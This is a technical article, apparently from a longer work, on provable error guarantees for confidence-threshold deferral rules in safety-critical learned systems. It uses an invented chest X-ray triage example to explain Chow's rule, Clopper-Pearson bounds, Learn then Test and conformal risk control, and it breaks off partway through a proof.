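# Provable guarantees for confidence thresholds on learned components in safety-critical systems

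## How a confidence threshold works and what can be proved about it

Many safety-critical systems now contain a learned component, which is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Such a component makes mistakes, and nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will make them. One common safeguard is to have the component produce a confidence score with each output, which should rank outputs by how likely they are to be right. The system accepts an output, meaning it acts on it, if the score is above a threshold fixed by the designers. Otherwise it defers, meaning it passes the case to a fallback such as a person, a simpler controller or a safe stop. Statisticians have studied this arrangement since the 1950s as classification with a reject option, and machine-learning researchers now mostly call it selective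 classification.

Confidence thresholds interest safety engineers because they are simple enough to prove things about. A network with millions of weights is usually hard to explain, but when its score is high, one can still prove statements about how often it is wrong or about what it can never output. These two kinds of statement rest on different assumptions.

### A classifier that clears chest X-rays

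Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 8,500 are normal and 1,500 show something a radiologist should report. A classifier gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 for "normal". If the score is above the threshold, the system clears the scan, which means it sends out a normal report and no human looks at the image. Every other scan goes to a radiologist, who is the fallback. An error is a cleared scan that is abnormal, and the hospital wants at most 1% of cleared scans to be errors.

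Three rates describe how the rule performs. The acceptance rate is the share of all cases that the system accepts. The literature calls this "coverage", a word with a different meaning in conformal prediction. The selective error is the share of accepted cases that are wrong. The joint error is the share of all cases that are accepted and wrong, which equals the acceptance rate times the selective error. The figures below are invented and represent the true long-run rates, which a real hospital could only estimate.

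| Threshold | Scans cleared | Errors among them | Acceptance rate | Selective error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8,600 | 430 | 86% | 5.0% | 4.30% |
| 0.95 | 7,900 | 158 | 79% | 2.0% | 1.58% |
| 0.98 | 7,000 | 42 | 70% | 0.6% | 0.42% |
| 0.99 | 5,500 | 22 | 55% | 0.4% | 0.22% |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 6 | 30% | 0.2% | 0.06% |

A higher threshold reduces errors but gives the radiologist more work. At 0.98 the hospital clears 70% of its scans and meets its target with some room to spare. The 42 errors in that row are 0.6% of cleared scans, 0.42% of all scans, and 2.8% of the 1,500 abnormal scans, so it matters which rate is quoted. Joint error, the rate over all scans, is the easiest to make look good, because a rule that clears one scan in a thousand has a joint error of at most 0.1% even if every scan it clears is abnormal.

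The example is close to real practice. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report that Oxipit holds a European CE mark for a product that does this job, though British radiation rules still require a human to sign every report. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran a different commercial tool on 1,670 scans from two Dutch hospitals. At a strict threshold, the tool marked 314 scans as normal, but three radiologists found some abnormality in 60 of these and an urgent one in 4. At the vendor's default threshold, it marked 753 as normal, of which 311 had some abnormality and 28 had an urgent one. The selective error at the strict threshold is therefore 19% if any abnormality counts as an error, or 1.3% if only urgent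 ones do. Nash and colleagues note that the profession has no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray.

The mix of patients matters just as much. Of the 1,670 Dutch scans, 520 had urgent or critical findings. Even a perfect tool could not have cleared 70% of all the scans with 1% errors, because too few were harmless.

### Why a score of 0.99 is not a 99% chance

Most classifiers compute their score with a function called softmax. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, and softmax exponentiates each number and divides it by the total, which gives positive scores that sum to 1. With two classes, a gap of 4.6 between the raw numbers gives the class with the larger number a score of 0.99. The scores have the form of probabilities, but the calculation doesn't take into account how often the network is right.

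*MUSE* (2026), which presents a network for radar signals, calls a score well calibrated if, among all cases with a score of 0.9, the output is right 90% of the time, and likewise for other scores. The network was overconfident on all four of its datasets, with scores higher than its accuracy. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one constant, fitted on held-out data, before applying softmax. In *MUSE* this removed only 45% to 70% of the measured calibration error. Overconfidence of this kind is widespread. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) credits this finding to Guo and colleagues, who studied modern high-accuracy networks, but adds that later researchers found vision transformers, a newer design, better calibrated than earlier convolutional networks.

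The invented hospital has the same problem. Of the 900 scans that score between 0.95 and 0.98, 116 (13%) are abnormal. If the scores were calibrated, only 2% to 5% would be. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 is an average over all the scans that receive it, so some of those patients may be at far higher risk than others.

Calibration matters less for a threshold rule than one might expect, because the rule only needs scores that put the cases in a good order, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Dividing the 4.6 gap from the earlier scan by a temperature of 2 lowers the scan's score from 0.99 to 0.91. With two classes, this rescaling keeps all the scans in the same order, so a hospital that also moves its threshold from 0.99 to 0.91 clears exactly the same scans as before. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective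 Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make the more general point that rescaling has little effect on the trade-off between errors and acceptance if it preserves the order, or nearly does. Better ordering does affect the trade-off. When Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one gave 10% errors at 60% acceptance and the other gave more than 20%.

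Rabanser and Papernot also give an upper limit on accuracy at each acceptance rate. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of all cases, and no case is inherently ambiguous, a perfect ordering would accept up to that share with no errors. Beyond it, the best possible accuracy at acceptance rate *c* is *a*/*c*. In the invented hospital, clearing every scan would be right 85% of the time, so a perfect ordering would give 1.2% errors at 86% acceptance, against 5% in the table. No known method closes this gap reliably. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner. They also warn that the softmax score can be high on mistakes as well as on correct outputs, in which case no threshold can separate the two.

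### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow gave the classical answer to where the threshold should sit in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Put a cost on an error and a cost on a deferral, and take each case by itself. If *p* is the true probability that the output is right, given the input, then accepting costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error on average, and deferring costs the cost of a deferral. The cheaper choice is to accept when

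$$p > 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a deferral}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule and notes that only the ratio of the two costs matters.

If a radiologist's reading counts as a loss of 1 and a missed abnormality as a loss of 100, Chow's rule clears a scan only if *p* is above 0.99. The total losses for the rows of the table agree. At a threshold of 0.98, the loss is 3,000 from deferrals and 4,200 from errors, or 7,200 in all. The total is 6,700 at 0.99 and 7,600 at 0.999. The threshold of 0.99 has the lowest total of the five in the table, even though 0.98 already meets the 1% target. This is because the target applies to the average over all cleared scans, and the easy ones lower that average. The 1,500 scans that score between 0.98 and 0.99 include 20 abnormal ones, or 1.3%, so having a radiologist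 read them results in a smaller loss than clearing them.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows how the two ways of setting a threshold are related. Instead of using costs, one can seek the highest acceptance rate with selective error below a target, or the lowest selective error at a given acceptance rate. The best rule still has Chow's form, accepting a case when its expected loss is below a cut-off and, if necessary, deciding at random for cases exactly at the cut-off. When one starts from a target error, the cut-off for a single case is never stricter than the target, for the same reason as in the X-ray example.

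In practice, people mostly set a target because the losses are so hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to say how bad disengaging is compared with a wrong manoeuvre. The best threshold is also sensitive to the losses chosen. If a missed abnormality is assigned a loss of 50 units instead of 100, the threshold with the lowest loss in the table is 0.98 instead of 0.99.

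A larger problem is that Chow's rule is optimal only if one knows the true class probabilities, which nobody does. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) gives a counterexample with two overlapping bell curves. In the overlap, the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other, so a single threshold accepts some cases it should reject and rejects some it should accept. No single threshold fixes both errors, but a separate threshold for each class can. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that one doesn't need the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it lies on. That may be manageable with a threshold of 0.8, but with a threshold of 0.99 it means telling 98.5% from 99.5%, which takes hundreds of comparable cases.

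### Three forms of guarantee

Because the true probabilities are out of reach, the provable results start elsewhere. Some start from the network itself, as a mathematical function. Others start from a calibration sample: labelled cases, not used in training, from which one computes the threshold or a bound on its error. (The word has little to do with calibrated scores; a hospital can use such a sample and leave the scores as they are.)

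A calibration sample is informative only if its cases resemble the cases to come. The weakest standard assumption that makes this precise is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of all the cases, old and new, stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are scans drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive, although these are not independent because each draw changes what is left. Scans from before and after the purchase of a new X-ray machine are in general not exchangeable. Repeat visits cause a different problem, because the component tends to be right on both scans of a patient or wrong on both. Schalekamp and colleagues kept only each patient's first scan, which meant dropping 462 scans.

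In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the component's output on input *x*, *s*(*x*) is its score and *t* is the threshold. A logical guarantee is a statement about every input in some region *R*:

$$\text{for all } x \in R:\quad s(x) > t \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(x, f(x)).$$

The guarantee is that whenever an input lies in the region and its score is above the threshold, the output has the property φ. It covers every such input without exception and involves no frequencies, so it needs no calibration sample and no assumption about which inputs will occur. However, the region and the property must both be specified exactly. Nobody has a formula for "contains a tumour", so for X-rays the property has to be more modest, for example that no small change in brightness turns a cleared scan into one that the classifier labels abnormal.

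A high-probability bound is a statement about almost every calibration sample. Write *S* for the sample, *t*<sub>S</sub> for the threshold computed from it, and err(*t*<sub>S</sub>) for the true selective error at that threshold:

$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,\mathrm{err}(t_S) \le \alpha\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This means that for all but a share δ of the samples the hospital might have drawn, the true selective error is at most α. Geifman and El-Yaniv state their goal in this form. The probability refers to the drawing of the sample. Once the hospital has its sample, the true error is either at most α or above it, and the hospital cannot tell which. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, makes the typical assumptions that calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from one population, and that the researchers fix the model, the scores and the list of candidate thresholds before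 they look at any calibration label.

An average guarantee is a statement about the next case, averaged over the calibration samples as well:

$$\Pr_{S,\,(X,Y)}\big[\,f(X) \ne Y \;\big|\; s(X) > t_S\,\big] \le \alpha.$$

Suppose we draw a sample, use it to set the threshold, and then draw one new input *X* with true answer *Y*. The guarantee is that if the system accepts *X*, the chance of an error is at most α. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states the target for a confidence threshold this way. Guarantees of this kind can often assume exchangeability instead of independence.

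Neither the average guarantee nor the high-probability bound implies the other. Suppose a hundred hospitals each have their own calibration sample and all have the same acceptance rate. If ninety have a true selective error of 0.5% and ten have 5.5%, the average is 1%. An average guarantee at 1% then holds, even though ten of the hospitals exceed five times that rate. If instead ninety-five hospitals have an error of 1% and five have 10%, a high-probability bound at 1% with δ = 0.05 holds, but the average is 1.45%. A hospital that has to answer for its own error rate would probably prefer the high-probability bound, while a regulator who counts errors across the country might prefer the average guarantee.

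### The component, the rule and the system

It takes separate proofs to show that the component has its stated property, that the deferral rule meets its error bound, and that the system is safe. People often confuse these three claims.

A classifier that gives every scan a score of 0.999 for "normal" fully satisfies the brightness property, but it clears all 1,500 abnormal scans, for a selective error of 15%. Conversely, a network may change its output when someone alters a few pixels and still err on only 0.6% of the scans it clears in ordinary hospital use. In the Dutch study, one of the urgent findings that the tool missed was a mass at the root of the left lung. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that this mass fell outside the ten kinds of abnormality the tool scores. If so, a correct proof that all ten scores behave as specified would not have prevented the miss.

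A guarantee for the threshold rule is also far from a guarantee for the whole system. Nash and colleagues describe a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss whose chest X-ray is normal, but who may still need a CT scan. If the automatic report closes the case, the patient may have an undetected cancer even though the classifier was right and the error bound holds. The bound also doesn't cover what happens to the 3,000 scans that went to the radiologist, 1,458 of which were abnormal. And it counts all errors equally, so 42 missed rib fractures and 42 missed tumours give the same error rate of 0.6%.

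## Bounding the error among accepted cases from a labelled sample

The hospital doesn't know the true error rates in the table, but it can estimate them from a calibration sample. Suppose the sample has about 1,430 scans. At a threshold of 0.98 the classifier clears 1,000 of them, and 3 of these are abnormal, so the observed selective error is 0.3%. The true rate could be higher, because another 1,430 scans might have contained more errors. If the hospital chose 0.98 before looking at this sample, it can calculate an upper limit on the true rate exactly.

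### The exact binomial bound

Each calibration scan is deferred, cleared correctly or cleared wrongly. If the scans are independent draws from one population, they all have the same probability of each outcome. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this to prove that, given the number of scans cleared, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the true selective error *r*, the unknown probability that a cleared scan was cleared wrongly. The calculation therefore doesn't need the deferred scans. If the system clears 1,000 scans, the number of errors is distributed like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *r*.

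If *m* is the number of accepted cases, the chance of seeing at most *k* errors among them is

$$F(k; m, r) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, r^{j} (1-r)^{m-j}.$$

This chance falls as *r* grows. For 3 errors in 1,000, it is 15% if the true rate is 0.6%, 5% if it is 0.77%, and 1% if it is 1%. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the value of *r* at which the chance equals δ. With δ = 0.05, the hospital's bound is 0.77%, which meets the 1% target. Statistical software computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *m* − *k*.

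The bound is too low only if the sample contains so few errors that the probability of seeing that many or fewer was below δ. This happens in at most a fraction δ of samples. The argument uses no large-sample approximation and assumes nothing about how the network works.

Simpler formulas exist, but they can give much looser bounds when errors are rare. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) also try Hoeffding's inequality, which adds the square root of ln(1/δ)/(2*m*) to the observed rate. For the hospital, this gives a bound of 4.2% instead of 0.77%. At the same observed rate, the hospital would need more than 30,000 cleared scans to get this bound below 1%.

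Even the exact bound is hard to meet: with 1,000 cleared scans, it stays below 1% only if there are at most 4 errors. The hypothetical classifier has a true error of 0.6%, so it makes 6 errors per 1,000 on average and would pass on only about 28% of calibration samples of that size. The hospital with 3 errors was therefore lucky. With 5,000 cleared scans in the sample, the same classifier would pass more than 90% of the time.

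The hospital can also fix a rank in advance instead of a score, for example by putting the threshold at the 1,001st highest score in the sample. The threshold then depends on the data, but *Certified by Abstention* (2026) shows that the 1,000 cases above it still behave like independent draws from the accepted population, provided scores have no ties. The count excludes the case at the threshold.

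### Choosing among thresholds

Few hospitals would know beforehand that 0.98 is a good threshold. A hospital could choose one by trying many thresholds on the calibration sample and keeping the one that clears the most scans with a bound below 1%. Each bound is valid by itself, but this search tends to select thresholds at which the sample happens to contain few errors.

Testing even two thresholds can break the 5% guarantee. Suppose the stricter one accepts 500 calibration scans, the looser one accepts those and another 500, and the true selective error at both is just above 1%, so both should fail. The stricter one passes if it has at most 1 error in 500, which has a 4.0% chance of happening. The looser one passes if it has at most 4 errors in 1,000, which has a 2.9% chance. The chance that at least one passes is 5.7%. With 50 thresholds, each tested on its own separate sample, that chance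 could reach 92%. It is lower when the thresholds are tested on a single sample, because they share many of their scans, but how much lower depends on the classifier.

The standard fix is a union bound, also called the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of the 50 bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, however much the sets of accepted cases overlap. If the hospital computes each bound with δ = 0.05/50 = 0.001, all 50 hold at once for at least 95% of samples, so it can choose any of the 50 thresholds.

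| Errors in 1,000 accepted scans | Bound for one threshold fixed in advance | Bound when choosing among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.92% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 1.12% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 1.30% |
| 4 | 0.91% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1.64% |

The same 3 errors now give a bound of 1.30%, so the hospital misses its target. To meet it, the hospital could have at most 1 error in 1,000, instead of 4. More data would help. With 6 errors in 2,000 accepted scans, the observed rate is the same, but the corrected bound is 0.90%.

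The correction has to cover every option the hospital might have chosen, including alternative scores and sample sizes. *ShiftGuard* corrects for every combination of scoring method, threshold and calibration size. It also checks two error targets, but did not have to correct for that because a valid upper bound stays valid whichever target it is compared with.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

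Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a procedure in 2017 that looks at far fewer thresholds. They called it Selection with Guaranteed Risk, and it uses a binary search:

1. Sort the *n* calibration cases by score, and set a target error and a δ.
2. Put the threshold at the score of the middle case, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound with δ divided by the number of steps in the whole search, which is log₂ *n* rounded up.
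4. If the bound is below the target, move to the middle of the looser half. Otherwise move to the middle of the stricter half.
5. Repeat until the steps run out, then return the last threshold and its bound.

The search takes 11 steps on a sample of 1,430 scans. If it ended at a threshold with 3 errors in 1,000 accepted scans, the bound would be 1.11%, which is lower than 1.30% but still above the target. With 2 errors, the bound would be 0.94%, which meets the target.

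The published proof sketch has a gap because it treats each threshold the search visits as fixed in advance, when every threshold after the first depends on errors the search has already counted. The search visits 11 thresholds on any one sample, but which ones it visits depends on the sample, so a strict union bound must count every threshold it might have visited. Fixing the list of thresholds in advance avoids this problem. The procedure is still used, as in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

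Geifman and El-Yaniv's best-known result was on ImageNet. They calibrated on about 25,000 images, tested on another 25,000 and set δ to 0.001. Under "top-5" scoring, an output counts as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. With a target error of 2% on this measure, the ResNet-50 network accepted 59% of the test images with an error of 1.89%. When only the best guess counted, it accepted 26% at the same target. The paper presented the 2% as guaranteed with 99.9% probability.

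The printed figures do not support that probability. On the calibration images, the network accepted 59.4% with an error of 1.81%, or about 269 errors among 14,850 accepted images. With δ = 0.001 and 15 search steps, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 2.3% for these counts, but the paper reports 2.0%. Even without correction for the search, the bound would be about 2.2%. The test error is still good evidence about that network because it comes from separate images, but the paper should have stated a weaker guarantee or used a stricter threshold.

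### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing a threshold as hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true selective error is above the target, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies the threshold as safe. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the target. For 3 errors in 1,000 and a target of 1%, it is 0.010. This is below 0.05, so a single test certifies the threshold, but it is above 0.001, so a test corrected for 50 thresholds does not. These results match the earlier ones because the p-value is at most δ exactly when the Clopper-Pearson bound is at most the target.

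This framing lets the hospital use better methods for running many tests than dividing δ by their number. In fixed-sequence testing, the hospital orders the thresholds, normally from strict to loose, before it sees the calibration labels. It tests each one in turn at the full δ of 0.05, stops at the first failure, and certifies every threshold that passed.

No correction is necessary. The hospital cannot certify any unsafe threshold without certifying the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. So the chance of making even one false certification is also at most δ, whether the list has 5 thresholds or 5,000. If the hospital reaches 0.98 in this way and finds 3 errors in 1,000, it may clear scans at 0.98 after all.

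A sequence of tests that starts at the strictest threshold can end early. In the invented table, the strictest threshold is 0.999, where the classifier clears 30% of scans, or about 429 of the calibration sample. With so few scans, a single error raises the bound to 1.1% and ends the sequence. The true error rate at this threshold is only 0.2%, but 58% of samples would contain at least one error. The hospital would do better to start at a looser threshold, although it would then certify nothing if that one failed. It can also start from several thresholds and divide δ among them. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this version to decide when a language model should decline to answer.

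In the ImageNet experiment on selective classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for checking, with a target error of 15% and δ = 0.1. They considered 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 1, excluded those that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits. They plot the selective errors and the share of abstentions but do not state an acceptance rate for the chosen thresholds. The choice of test affects how low the observed error must be for a threshold to be certified. For example, if a threshold accepts 4,000 of the 5,000 calibration images, a test at the full δ certifies it with an observed error of up to 14.3%, while a union bound over 1,001 thresholds requires 12.9% or less.

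Across their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more than the Bonferroni correction. In an experiment that controlled two error rates at once, a generalised version of fixed-sequence testing exceeded the limits in 10% of splits, the most that δ = 10% allows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* later compared Learn then Test on ImageNet with conformal risk control, which only bounds the error on average over calibration samples. Learn then Test tended to be more cautious, as expected given its stronger guarantee.

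### Question answering and mammograms

Wang and colleagues applied the Clopper-Pearson bound to language models that answer questions. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. They used half the questions for calibration and half for testing, with δ = 0.05, and repeated the split at random 100 times. For multiple choice, the score was the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, which is low when one option dominates. For open-ended questions, they sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning and took the entropy over the groups. The system accepts an answer if the entropy is low enough.

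With the largest model, Qwen-2.5-14B, and an error limit of 15% on CommonsenseQA, the rule kept 85% of the correct answers, while an earlier method, conformal alignment, kept 49%. At a limit of 19%, the rule kept all the correct answers. Wang and colleagues report this share instead of the acceptance rate, but one can estimate the acceptance rate by multiplying the share by the model's accuracy and dividing by one minus the selective error. With 85% kept and a selective error just under 15%, the acceptance rate is about the same as the model's accuracy, which the result at 19% suggests is a little over 80%.

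The evidence for the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The plots show the mean and standard deviation of the test error over the 100 splits, and the mean stays below the limit. But a high-probability bound means that individual splits will rarely exceed the limit, which a mean cannot confirm. With another model and a limit of 25%, Hoeffding's bound kept 92% of correct answers and Clopper-Pearson kept 79%. This seems backwards, because Hoeffding's bound is looser and so always leads to a threshold at least as strict. It is probably because Wang and colleagues scored a split as zero whenever its test error exceeded the limit, which penalises Clopper-Pearson more because its test error is closer to the limit.

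COIN also has a problem in how it picks its threshold. Under its formula, a threshold qualifies only if it and all stricter ones pass. This is fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction for multiple testing, but no threshold could qualify because the strictest ones accept too few answers to pass. A later passage instead describes taking the loosest threshold that passes. That does need a correction, even if the true error rises steadily as the threshold loosens, because each unsafe threshold has its own chance of passing by luck. Excluding thresholds with too few cases, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did, and then testing the rest in order, strictest first, would fix the problem.

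In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to dismiss screening mammograms that clearly show no cancer, so that no radiologist has to read them. This task is much closer to the X-ray example. They trained the classifier with a penalty for cancers whose scores came close to the dismissal threshold, then computed a 99% Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of dismissed cases that had cancer. They used one dataset of 5,997 cases from Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of them with cancer, and another of 11,913 examinations from the United States and Australia, 486 of them with cancer.

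When the system had to keep 98% of cancers for the radiologist, it dismissed 19.7% of cases in the Canadian dataset and 14.3% in the second dataset. With ordinary training, it dismissed 7.0% of the second dataset and could not meet the requirement on the Canadian one. A classifier trained on the second dataset and tested on the Canadian one dismissed 13.0%. These acceptance rates are far below the invented hospital's 70%, but they would still save real work if they hold up. On the Canadian data, the 98% requirement allows at most 2 missed cancers among about 1,184 dismissed cases. For a threshold fixed in advance, 2 errors in 1,184 give a 99% upper confidence bound of 0.7% on the error rate among dismissed cases.

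### What the bound assumes

The calibration cases must be independent draws from the population the system will meet. Shafie and colleagues had 26,988 images from the 5,997 Canadian cases, and they computed the bound over cases because images of the same patient are not independent. Whether one counts images or patients can decide the result. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 cleared scans were two near-identical scans from each of 500 patients, with 2 patients misread both times. Counting scans gives 4 errors in 1,000 and a bound of 0.91%, while counting patients gives 2 errors in 500 and a bound of 1.25%.

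The model and everything that feeds into its score must stay frozen after calibration. If the supplier retrains the network or changes how the software crops images, the bound no longer applies to the component in use. Cross-validation raises a similar issue. Shafie and colleagues trained five networks, each of which scored the fifth of the cases it was not trained on. A bound computed from the pooled scores would apply to the five networks together, but a clinic would presumably install only one.

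The calibration data must also not have been used before. A network tends to make fewer errors on scans it was trained on, so an error rate measured on those scans comes out too low. Using the sample to pick the best of several networks, or to decide when to stop training, has a similar but milder effect. If a threshold of 0.98 fails and a hospital then tries 0.985 on the same sample, that is a second test, which the hospital must have planned for in advance.

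Finally, the labels must be right, which in medicine is often the hardest condition to meet. The bound limits the rate of recorded errors. Suppose the radiologist who labelled the calibration scans never calls a normal scan abnormal, but recognises only a share *s* of the abnormalities among the cleared scans. The true selective error is then the recorded rate divided by *s*. If *s* is 70%, the hospital's bound of 0.77% becomes 1.1%, which exceeds the target. To meet the target, the radiologist must recognise at least 77% of these abnormalities. The radiologist's accuracy on abnormal scans in general may overstate *s*, because the classifier has already missed these abnormalities and they may well be the hardest to see.

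Mistakes in the other direction are safer, but they can rule out a good threshold. If the labeller wrongly marks 1 normal scan in 200 as abnormal, the 3 errors in 1,000 become about 8, the bound rises to 1.4%, and the hospital has to reject the threshold.

Correcting either kind of mistake requires better labels, because more calibration data only tightens the bound around the wrong rate. In the Canadian mammography data, laboratory analysis helped confirm the cancers, and a case counted as normal only if no cancer appeared during at least two years of follow-up. COIN's default for open questions is much cruder. It counts an answer as correct if a small language model rates its similarity to the reference answer above 0.7, so its bound limits disagreement with that rating. Wang and colleagues also tried two other automatic judges, and the average error stayed below the limit, but they measured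 each judge's error only against its own labels.

### When the confidence score is poor

The derivation doesn't assume that the score is informative, so the guarantee holds even if it isn't. If the score were pure noise, each threshold would clear a random selection of scans, and 15% of them would be abnormal no matter how strict the threshold was. The Clopper-Pearson bound would still be valid. To certify a 1% target, the hospital would need at least 299 cleared scans without an error, which practically never happens when the true rate is 15%. It would therefore send every scan to the radiologist and gain nothing from the classifier.

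The failure appears differently in each procedure. Learn then Test returns an empty list of thresholds. Selection with Guaranteed Risk always returns a threshold with a bound, but Geifman and El-Yaniv warn in a footnote that the bound can be far from the target when the score is badly skewed. A hospital that used the threshold without checking the bound could clear scans at almost any error rate.

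Real scores are seldom pure noise, but they vary widely in quality. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares three scores for the same ImageNet classifier, using a method that bounds the expected share of errors among accepted labels. The highest softmax output separated right from wrong labels well. The energy score, also computed from the network's raw outputs, did not, and with it the method kept few of the correct labels.

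Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *RetinaGuard*, measured how many cases a system that screens photographs of the retina could accept when conformal risk control limited the joint error to 5%. This guarantee also holds on average. With the weaker of their two classifiers, the system accepted 10.3% of cases using the classifier's own confidence, and 37.0% using a score that also took into account disagreement with a second network. With the stronger classifier, the gain was only a few percentage points, because the classifier's own uncertainty already contained most of the information the second network could add.

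## Guarantees that hold on average over calibration samples

Under a high-probability bound, the hospital can certify a 1% target with 1,000 cleared scans only if it sees at most 4 errors, although a true rate of 1% would produce 10 on average. A guarantee that holds on average permits almost all of those 10. It also requires only exchangeability, and its proof takes a few lines. However, an individual hospital's error rate can be well above the average.

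### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. It gives a set of answers, called the prediction set, instead of a single answer, and guarantees the set's coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The split version works with an already trained network and a separate calibration sample.

Suppose the hospital has 999 calibration scans. It gives each one a strangeness value (the literature calls it a nonconformity score), for example 1 minus the classifier's score for the true answer. An abnormal scan that scored 0.98 for "normal" then has a strangeness of 0.98. If the calibration scans and a new scan are exchangeable and no two values are equal, the new scan is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in order of strangeness. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990,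 which happens exactly when its strangeness is below the 990th smallest calibration value.

The system cannot compute the new scan's strangeness without the true answer, so it tries each possible answer and keeps those that would give a strangeness no higher than the 990th calibration value. This set contains the true answer with a probability of 99%. For *n* calibration cases and a permitted failure rate α, the cut-off is the calibration value with rank (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

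If the cut-off is 0.97, the set leaves out an answer only if it scores below 0.03. A scan that scores 0.98 for "normal" gets a set containing only "normal", while one that scores 0.95 gets both answers, which is useless as a report. The natural policy is to clear a scan if its set contains only "normal" and defer it otherwise. This is an ordinary threshold rule with a threshold of 0.97.

### Coverage does not bound the error among single answers

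The 99% coverage applies to all scans, including those whose set contains both answers. Those sets are never wrong, so all the errors occur in the other sets. Suppose that, of 10,000 scans, 7,300 get the set "normal" (81 of these are abnormal), 400 get the set "abnormal" (19 of these are normal), and 2,300 get both answers. Coverage is exactly 99%, but the error rate is 1.3% among single answers and 1.1% among cleared scans, so the hospital misses its target.

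Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the general formula for two classes. If ε is the probability that the set misses the true answer, the error rate among single answers is

$$\frac{\varepsilon - \Pr(\text{empty set})}{\Pr(\text{single answer})}.$$

The formula includes empty sets because they always miss the true answer. They occur only when the classifier is so accurate that the cut-off falls below 0.5. Without them, the formula is ε divided by the share of single answers. At 99% coverage, 20% of single answers can be wrong if only 5% of scans get one, and all of them can be wrong if only 1% do.

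A classifier may give few single answers. In one experiment by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on a dataset of 1,055 chemicals gave single answers for at most about 40% of cases, whatever coverage they asked for. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a way to build sets so that more of them hold a single answer at the same coverage. This lowers the permitted error rate among single answers, because the same 1% is spread over more of them, but that rate stays above 1% unless every set holds exactly one answer.

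### Conformal risk control

Since the hospital only needs a threshold, it can also control the errors it cares about directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rank argument from coverage to any bounded loss that can only fall as a parameter rises. For a threshold *t*, let *L*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) be the loss on calibration case *i*, and let *B* be the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest threshold for which

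$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Adding *B* amounts to assuming that the next case has the worst possible loss. The method guarantees that the expected loss on that case is at most α.

Joint error fits this scheme. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a case and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can turn accepted cases into deferred ones but not the reverse, so the loss never increases. With 999 calibration scans and a target of 1%, the formula requires the number of accepted errors plus 1 to be at most 10. The hospital therefore uses the lowest threshold at which the system clears at most 9 abnormal scans.

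The proof compares this threshold with another, *t*′, which the hospital could compute only if it knew the new scan's answer. The threshold *t*′ is the loosest at which at most 10 of all 1,000 scans are accepted and wrong.

1. At the hospital's threshold, at most 9 of the 999 calibration scans are accepted and wrong. The new scan can add at most 1, so the total is at most 10. The hospital's threshold is therefore at least as strict as *t*′.
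2. Because the loss can only fall as the threshold rises, the new scan's loss at the hospital's threshold is no greater than its loss at *t*′.
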